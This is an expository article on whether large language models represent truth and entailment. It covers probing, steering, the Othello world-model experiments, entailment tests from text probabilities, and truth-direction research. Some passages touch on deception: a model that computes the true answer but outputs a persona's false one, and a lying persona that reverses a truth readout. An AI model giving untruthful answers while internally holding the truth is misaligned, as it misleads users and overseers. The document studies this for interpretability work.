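# Whether large language models encode logical implication and the difference between true and false statements

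## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and almost none to "banana". To write a longer passage, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. Some researchers hold that the computation in capable models separates true statements from false ones and tracks which statements imply which others, in addition to reproducing which words tend to follow which. In their view, this amounts to a partial model of the world.

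The computation runs through a series of steps called layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, which has thousands of entries in real models. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's hidden state separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The prediction depends only on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that list.

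The first stage of training adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. Post-training then turns this base model into a chat model, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Neither stage directly rewards truth. A model could still learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because doing so helps it predict text or earn high ratings, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models do this.

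### Truth, entailment and two ways of tracking implication

Three sentences will serve as an example throughout:

- Paris is in France.
- Every city in France is in Europe.
- Paris is in Europe.

A statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it, and all three statements are true. Entailment is a relation between statements. The first two together entail the third (assuming that Paris is a city) because the third must be true if they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts this necessity with inductive arguments, whose premises only make the conclusion very likely. Validity is the corresponding property of whole arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false.

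An argument's validity therefore does not depend on whether its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* quotes a 1936 passage in which the logician Alfred Tarski held that neither knowledge of the things under discussion nor replacing their names with others can affect whether a conclusion follows. If "Lima" replaces "Paris" and "Asia" replaces "Europe", the argument stays valid although every line is now false. Reordering the original gives an invalid argument made of true statements: every city in France is in Europe, Paris is in Europe, so Paris is in France. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" shows that it is invalid, because the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. A model that checked only whether the conclusion was true would misjudge the validity of both arguments.

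"Tracking implication" can mean two things. The first is the ability to judge whether a proposed conclusion follows from premises when the prompt contains both. To pass, the model must accept the argument about Lima and reject the reordered one about Paris.

The other sense concerns what a model has stored. Suppose a model has learned in training that Paris is in France and that every city in France is in Europe. The question is whether, when no prompt mentions either premise, it also holds that Paris is in Europe, and whether that would change if the stored premises changed. A correct answer alone proves little, since "Paris" and "Europe" often appear together in text and a bare association would produce the same answer. The philosophy paper *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) distinguishes inference, a move from premise beliefs to a conclusion belief, from mere association,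 and argues that models at most associate. A model could be good at judging arguments and still store its facts as disconnected items, or the reverse, so a result about one sense does not carry over to the other.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. For truth, they collect many statements whose truth they know, run each one through the model, and save the hidden state *h* of its last token at some layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

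*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones, and they test the result on statements that the probe has not met. The weights pick out a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along it, it is a truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the idea with imaginary hidden states of just two numbers, so that each statement is a dot on a page: the true dots lie towards one end of an arrow and the false dots towards the other. The probe never receives the sentence itself. It has to tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" by the numbers alone.

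A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Ten true and ten false statements make a hundred true-false pairs, and if the true statement scores higher in ninety of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but scores the false statements higher. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves in a model of the board game Othello by measuring how far the hidden state jumps from one move to the next. They got an AUROC of about 0.68, which is well above chance but too low to detect illegal moves reliably.

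A high score can also mean less than it seems to, because the wording of the statements may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

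In one well-known collection of true and false statements, classifiers that use only short runs of letters and words set a floor of 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements comparing the sizes of numbers. A probe trained and tested on these statements therefore provides almost no evidence about the model. When the classifiers and probes are trained on the number statements but tested on Spanish–English translations, the floor falls to 0.49, which is chance, while the probes reach 0.97. With the ceiling set at 1, the probes recover 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

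Probes only show a correlation. Steering tests for a causal effect by changing the hidden state during processing and observing the output. In the simplest version, the experimenter replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a candidate truth direction and α sets the size and sign of the push. For example, the experimenter could ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, push the hidden state towards the false end, and see whether the probability of "true" drops.

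### Four questions

The evidence on truth and implication in language models answers four questions, which people often run together:

1. Can someone read the information out of the hidden states?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Does it follow the world, or only the text?
4. Does it obey logic?

They roughly match four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein set for calling something inside a model belief-like. Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. Whether "belief" is the right word is a separate dispute.

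Their accuracy criterion, which concerns read-out, requires that what the probe decodes be mostly right on subjects where the model should be right, so "Paris is in France" is a fair test but "humans have free will" is not. But on settled, uncontroversial facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe could track any of these instead of truth and score just as well.

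A hidden state can also contain information that later layers may never use. The criterion of use therefore requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces its output, as it would draw on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain while an experimenter pushes its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. This test is harder than asking the model to label a sentence true or false, since the fact has to affect a decision about something else. The result is also harder to interpret, because true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, even though their outputs would differ.

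No single criterion fully tests whether a representation reflects the world or only the text. The closest is uniformity, which requires the same representation, decoded in the same way, to work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and every other subject. This rules out many accidents of wording, since a cue specific to sentences about cities will seldom help with sentences about numbers. It does not rule out a representation of "what most Westerners believe", which would also apply to every subject but would depend on people's beliefs rather than the facts. To distinguish truth from common belief, an experimenter needs cases where text and world disagree. One could precede "Paris is in France" with a speaker who insists that Paris is in Italy. If the probe's score then collapses, the signal depended on the conversation.

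Coherence, the last of the criteria, is the question about logic. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the decoded beliefs be consistent, or obey the probability axioms if they come in degrees, that they survive rephrasing, and that the method also work on combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". For the running example the axioms give a definite bound. If *A* and *B* entail *C*, then

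P(*C*) ≥ P(*A* and *B*) ≥ P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1.

To be consistent, a model that gives a probability of 0.95 to "Paris is in France" and 0.98 to "every city in France is in Europe" must give at least 0.93 to "Paris is in Europe". It must also give 0.05 to "Paris is not in France". Testing for this consistency doesn't require knowing the facts. For example, the probabilities that the Milky Way has an even and an odd number of stars should add up to 1 whatever the count is. But because the tests don't check facts, a model whose probabilities fit a consistent piece of fiction would also pass.

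### What a partial world model is: the Othello experiment

People use "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer a definition that builds on probing. Let *w* be a state of the world, *h*(*w*) the hidden state that results when the network processes data from it, and φ(*w*) a simplified description of the world, as a floor plan is of a room. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, a linear probe for instance, recovers the description:

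*g*(*h*(*w*)) = φ(*w*), at least approximately.

They add conditions to keep this from being trivial. An equally simple function should not be able to recover the description directly from the input or the output. For the world model to count as causal, it must determine some aspect of the network's output. Good performance alone is not enough, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing a model of the game.

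The standard illustration is an experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small eight-layer language model on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the state of a square can depend on much of the game so far. The transcripts listed only the squares played (E3, D3, C4 and so on), without the board or the rules. Training cut the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorised games cannot account for this, because another copy, trained on data that left out every game with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

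The probes then had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Slightly more powerful two-layer probes misclassified 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they read a network with random weights. This left some doubt about whether the model or the probe was working out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. Garg has since calculated that a record of who placed each disc, ignoring colour changes, gets only 81% of squares right under that coding.

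To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, Li and colleagues altered the hidden states partway through the computation until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the remaining layers run. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have supplied the right moves for these boards. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

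In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the model to a crow that hears two friends calling out their moves in a board game and starts calling legal moves itself. The probe corresponds to finding the position laid out in birdseed on the windowsill. The intervention corresponds to rearranging the seeds and hearing the crow call a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

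Together, the probe and the intervention show that, for this network and this game, the board state can be read out and the network uses it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in the later paper *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on pairs of games with conflicting rules and found that probes from one game could steer a model in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. This is something like uniformity on a small scale.

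Most likely, the model has a board representation and also uses some shortcuts. A list of legal moves reveals much of the board, so the probe may be reading the model's planned answer, and the intervention may only be changing that answer. But in the first half of a game, Nanda and colleagues did not find the correct moves appearing in an earlier layer than the correct board, which is evidence against this explanation. From about move 30 onwards, they increasingly did, though editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game.

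Such a world model is partial in the sense that it explains only some of the behaviour, and rules of thumb explain the rest. Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues recount a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games once the testers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not break down in this way. A world model can also be partial because it is local, meaning that it operates only for certain kinds of input. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will turn out to have local world models at most.

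Experiments with Othello transcripts can't show whether a model represents the world or only the text it was trained on. The moves in a transcript completely determine the board, and every transcript in the main training set was legal, so an accurate record of the text is also an accurate record of the world. This doesn't hold for sentences about Paris, because people also write false ones.

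## Why predicting text could teach truth and entailment

A base model learns from text alone, without labels for what is true or what follows from what. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, concluded that a system trained this way cannot learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is always about something outside language.

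Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict one islander's replies very well, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only send back an encouraging phrase that followed similar messages before. When she asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer, because it never connected "stick" or "bear" with any object. Listening for longer would not help, because the messages don't contain the missing information.

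Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't settle the argument, because they no longer learn from text alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, point out that training on human ratings adds a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks. They also prove a limit of their own. Let *M* be the meaning a speaker intends, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning splits into two parts:

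H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context, and only the context can resolve the second. The larger the total, the less often any method can recover the intended meaning from the words, however much text it has learned from. For example, a builder who shouts "Slab!" wants someone to bring one, but a listener can't tell that from the word alone. The words "Paris is in France" nearly fix what a speaker means, so the limit restricts learning about such sentences much less.

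Learning entailment and truth also requires less than learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Entailment is a relation between sentences, so a learner might recover it without connecting any word to an object. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn something like entailment from sentence pairs labeled "entailed". It remains an open question whether ordinary text contains a usable substitute for those labels.

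### Entailment from what speakers avoid saying

One reply to Bender and Koller is that people's reasons for choosing their sentences affect which sentences appear together. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing because the first sentence entails it. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. A model that accurately predicts which sentence comes next would therefore have to reflect which sentences contradict or entail others.

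Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true, so *x* entails *y* if every situation in the first set is also in the second. A speaker who believes that the world is in state *w* produces a text *z* with probability

*p*(*z* | *w*) ∝ exp(α *I*(*z*; *w*) − *c*(*z*)).

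Here *I* is the information that the text gives a listener about *w*, *c* is the cost of producing it (its length, for example), and α is a positive number that weights information against cost. A sentence conveys no information exactly when the earlier sentences already imply it. Merrill and colleagues call such speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a balance between informing the listener and being brief. The language model never observes *w* and learns the average over many speakers with different beliefs.

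Their test for entailment uses only probabilities of texts:

score = log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$).

The symbol $ marks the end of the text, so *p*(*x*$) is the probability that someone says *x* and stops. The first two terms measure how likely speakers are to follow *x* with *y* rather than stop. The other two terms subtract the same measure for speakers who have just said *y* and could either repeat it or stop.

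If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* gives the listener no information, and neither does stopping. Only the costs then matter, so

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = exp(*c*($) − *c*(*y*)).

Repeating *y* after *y* is equally uninformative, so *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$) has the same value, and the score is 0. Suppose the effort of speaking is alone enough to make speakers only 1/20 as likely to add a pointless "I have a cat" as to stop. Both ratios are then 1/20, and their logarithms cancel. But "I have a dog" is new information to someone who has only heard "I have two cats". If speakers are half as likely to add it as to stop, but only 1/20 as likely to repeat it as to stop, the score is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3.

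The theorem requires speakers to believe what they say, but their beliefs can be false, so text written by sincere flat-earthers would teach entailment as well as text written by astronomers. The theorem also requires every possible state of belief to occur among the speakers. If nobody had ever doubted that Paris is in Europe, every sentence would seem to entail it, because nothing in the text would distinguish what follows from a premise from what is common knowledge.

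An ideal model would assign every text its exact probability, but real models do not. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10^10 sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences that are not in its training data, but the test depends on *p*(*yy*), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such texts are rare, so a model can estimate their probability badly with almost no effect on its overall performance. The test worked to some extent on a tiny artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, using a simple model that predicts each utterance from the two before it. Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would work for neural models and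 natural sentences.

### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, computed the score with models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, on four broad collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed pairs from others better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. But entailed pairs scored higher, whereas the theory predicts that they score lower. In real text, as the models had learned it, an entailed sentence is a comparatively likely continuation.

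Several details suggest that the pattern is more than an accident of one dataset. Models that predicted ordinary text better also did better on the reversed test. In training snapshots of Pythia-12B, performance on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. A classifier given only the four log-probabilities in the formula, without the sentences, learned roughly the reversed formula, with smaller weights on the two terms about repetition. The reversal also remained when contradictory pairs were left out, so it concerns the difference between sentences that follow and sentences that are merely compatible.

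On artificial sentence pairs that each tested one phenomenon, the direction that worked better depended on the phenomenon. The reversed test worked for passives, for rephrasings such as "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her", and for "all" and "some". The original direction worked better for the connectives "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. This makes it harder to treat the score as a sign of a general grasp of logic, since connectives are the plainest case of logical entailment and they need the opposite rule from most other cases.

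The proposed explanation is that people are far more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. Two automatic classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They roughly estimate that a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce about one such sentence in 100,000.

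About 44% of these redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains of a lemon in the beer and then insists that it was not an orange. People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something the first time. A modified test cancels out this kind of redundancy by repeating the first sentence several times in every term, so if that were the cause, the original direction should have returned. It did not. Another 36% of the cases were summaries or conclusions, such as a passage that rules out the alternatives for a fossil animal and then names the remaining group. For these, the researchers suggest that an explanation makes a later conclusion cheaper to process. If Δ(*x*, *y*) is the saving that *x* brings to *y* and *E*(*x*, *y*) is the score under the original theory, the observed score becomes

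*E*(*x*, *y*) + Δ(*x*, *y*) − Δ(*y*, *y*).

Premises often explain their conclusions, so a large Δ(*x*, *y*) could push entailed pairs above the rest. This account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why connectives should behave differently. The reversal might also come from systematic errors in the models' probabilities. A simpler possibility is that entailed sentences tend to share words and subject matter with their premises, which would make them more likely continuations even for a model that had learned nothing about entailment. A length baseline doesn't rule this out.

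An erratum also corrected the theorem, because rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can score about 0 too. The 2024 results therefore support the speaker model that led to the test much less than they support the general idea that the probabilities of sentence sequences carry some information about entailment.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) later reported a similar result for a narrower case, phrases such as "not to mention" that place two things on a scale. Text-only models with about 400 million parameters learned what these phrases mean, but much later in training than they learned the grammar. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much text as a person encounters, did clearly worse on both.

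### Why tracking truth would improve prediction

Sincere falsehoods don't undermine the theory of entailment, but they are the central problem for explaining how a model could learn truth, because it has to predict them too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth is useful for prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, if a text calls the moon landing a hoax, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow. A model that represents the first claim as false can use this to predict the second.

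Evidence for this comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events would be certainly false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The observed share was 0.09%, about twice as high. So finding one certainly false event in an article raises the chance that another event in it is certainly false from about 2% to about 4%.

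This is weak support for the hypothesis. The effect is small in absolute terms, and such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a meeting did not take place adds a "false" event to the data without making a false statement. The figures show that denials cluster in news articles, but they don't establish that falsehoods cluster on the internet.

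To find out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens:

*x* *y* *x*′ *y*′.

The tokens *x* and *x*′ are subjects, and *y* and *y*′ are attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ the sequence is true, meaning both attributes are correct, as in "Paris France Lima Peru". Otherwise both attributes are random, as in "Paris Japan Lima Norway". There are no stylistic cues, so the only hint about the second attribute's reliability is whether the first one is correct.

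The benefit of taking the hint has an exact size. Let there be *A* possible attributes, with *A* very large. A model that has memorised every fact but ignores the hint should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and each wrong one about (1 − ρ)/*A*. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log *A*.

A model that knows whether the sequence is true has no loss on true sequences. On false ones it still has to guess among *A* attributes, which costs log *A*, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log *A*. The difference between the two is

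H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. With logarithms to base 2, the gain per sequence is:

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Gain from tracking truth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The gain is largest when truth and falsehood are equally common and shrinks as falsehoods become rare. The formula applies to sequences whose two halves are always both true or both false. With clustering as loose as in the news articles, the gain would be far smaller than the formula gives.

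### How a small network can compute truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a one-layer network could do this. In their simplest version, each token has an input vector, and each possible prediction has an output vector that raises its score. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The attention mechanism multiplies the vector of each token so far by a learned matrix *W*, then averages the results.

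Training gives *W* a simple structure. Applied to a subject, it adds the output vector of the stored attribute and subtracts the subject's own input vector. Applied to an attribute, it does the reverse, adding the input vector of the subject that goes with it and subtracting the attribute's output vector. Four positive coefficients set the sizes of these terms. If all four equal 1, the sequence "Paris France" gives

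(France_out − Paris_in) + (Paris_in − France_out) = 0.

What the network has stored about Paris cancels what it has just read. For "Paris Peru", where Peru goes with Lima, nothing cancels:

(France_out − Paris_in) + (Lima_in − Peru_out).

This is a sum of four vectors at right angles to each other, so its squared length is 4. The network has in effect compared the statement with its memory, and the resulting vector is longer when the two don't match.

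A linear probe measures how far a vector points in some direction, so a difference in length alone doesn't give a truth direction. Before the next step, no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. With coefficients of 1, the hidden states for "Paris France" and "Lima Peru" add up to the same vector as those for "Paris Peru" and "Lima France", because the leftover terms of the two false statements cancel. Any linear score therefore has the same total for the true pair as for the false pair, so it cannot place both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

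Language models solve this with normalization, a standard operation that divides a hidden state by its length. At the attribute token, the hidden state consists of the token's own vector, a vector for its position in the sequence, and half of the sum worked out above (half because attention averages over two tokens). If the coefficients that govern positions are also equal, their contributions cancel here. The squared length is then 2 for a true statement and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Normalization therefore reduces the position vector's contribution from 1 to 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a true statement and to 1/√3 (about 0.58) for a false one. A probe that reads only this component, with a threshold of 0.64, separates every true statement from every false one.

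The same process changes the prediction. When the network reaches the second subject, the hidden state is shorter if the opening statement was true, so dividing by its length magnifies the score of the stored answer. After a false opening, the hidden state is longer and still contains a component that favours the first subject's stored attribute, so that attribute's score ties with the score of the second subject's. The network therefore concentrates probability on the stored answer after a true statement and spreads it out after a false one, which lowers the loss.

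When the researchers trained all the parameters of a one-layer network on data in which 99% of sequences were true, it learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, whether or not the first was correct. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident about the second attribute when the first was false. This second phase came later when false sequences were rarer, but it still occurred when 99.9% of sequences were true. It never occurred in the fully trainable network when all sequences were true.

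### From the toy model to language models

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with a more ordinary design on pairs of short English statements that were either both true or both false. These models went through the same two phases, which shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on four-token sequences. But it still relies on texts that the researchers arranged to satisfy the hypothesis.

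They therefore also tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on natural text, with statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers, consistent with many other results on truth directions in large models. Adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" hidden states at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after misleading statements. This direction therefore affects the model's predictions, as the hypothesis requires.

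The training history of a real model, Pythia-6.9B, fits less neatly. The researchers took public snapshots from throughout its training and gave each snapshot a series of statements, either all true or all false up to the last one. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the prediction was after a false context.

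| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Memorisation starts first, and the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. But the three measures mostly rise together, without the sudden second phase seen in the toy model. The researchers also did not find that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. They present the toy mechanism as one way a model could form a truth direction, and expect real models to use others as well.

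### What "true" means in these experiments

In the toy language, a subject's correct attribute is the one that appears with it most often. If most training sequences about Paris paired it with Japan, the network would store Japan, and "Paris France" would produce the mismatch. The mechanism detects disagreement with what the model has memorised, which coincides with falsehood only where the training text is mostly right. It also treats each fact separately. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their data leave out logical relations such as transitivity (if Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris is in Europe). A network could therefore have a perfect truth direction of this kind and still be unable to infer one fact from others.

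False attributes in the toy language are also random, while real falsehoods often follow a pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how much this matters by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability assigned to it and all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have written. When the errors were random, the largest of the four models in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, correct and wrong solutions were about equally probable at every model size. The correct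 solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and closer to 50% when the solutions were equally long.

Models slightly favored the truth over one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The overall result still limits what we can expect prediction to teach. Scattered mistakes about the location of Paris would tend to cancel out, but when many people hold a false belief and apply it consistently, training on prediction does little to make a model favor the truth.

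### The persona account

An older explanation, suggested in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), is that truthful sources resemble one another in ways a model can detect, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. By "truthful" the paper means consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. In this account, the model groups these sources into a truthful persona, infers from the context whether that persona is writing, and continues accordingly. Inferring the persona helps prediction because a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one text to the next, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains.

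Their first evidence comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the model's hidden states for the question predicted, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Because the model had not yet answered, the probe must have relied on something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

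Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, which suggests that the model had not simply become better at answering questions in general. On a separate set of misconceptions, however, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training still lowered it to 31%. Part of the large rise on TruthfulQA may come from patterns that a model can exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer.

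To test whether the persona structure of the training data is responsible, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations labelled with the speaker who produced them. Every operation had a true and a false interpretation, so the same expression in 3 and 2 could equal 5 (by addition) or 1 (by subtraction). In one version of the data, some speakers used the true interpretation for nearly every operation and others almost never did. In the other, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operations. The models then predicted each speaker's answers for operations they had not seen that speaker use. Models trained on the first version predicted true answers for speakers who had been truthful so far, while models trained on the second predicted false answers even for the most truthful speaker. The second version also contained true answers, but it gave the models no basis for linking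 truthfulness on one operation to truthfulness on another.

Linear probes could recover both the true and the false result from the hidden states of the models with consistent speakers just before they answered, whoever was speaking. The probes recovered the true result in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, well above the figures for an unrelated calculation. The small models apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the speaker. If large models work similarly, fine-tuning for truthfulness may only change which answer they select, and a model that gives an untruthful answer may still have computed the true one.

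Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona account, and the two are compatible. They differ in how a language model detects that a text is unreliable. In the persona account it can use style, while in the co-occurrence model it compares the first false statement with memory. An encyclopedia entry that places Paris in Japan in the usual neutral style would distinguish the two. A signal based on style should classify the entry as truthful, while one based on comparison with memory should not. On either account, the signal can depend on who seems to be speaking as well as on the statement. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence of this in much larger models. Giving Gemma-3-27B a lying persona reversed the sign of a readout that otherwise separated true from false statements, with smaller effects in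 Qwen-3.5-122B.

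## Reading the truth of simple statements from hidden states

Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks formed a truth direction when trained on texts designed to encourage one. Other researchers had already reported similar directions in larger models trained on ordinary text. The early work, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are small and weak by today's standards, but later studies still rely on its methods.

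### Early methods, 2022 and 2023

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to train a probe without labelled statements, partly because people may one day need to check answers they cannot judge themselves. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the rule that the probabilities of a clear-cut statement and its negation should sum to 1, since exactly one of them is true. Few other properties that a model might represent obey this rule.

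For each yes-or-no question, the method creates two texts, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". A linear probe gives the first a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the second a probability *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The second term is not enough alone either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of 0.

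One irrelevant property, whether the text ends in "Yes", also satisfies the rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since reversing a consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. For their evaluation, they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

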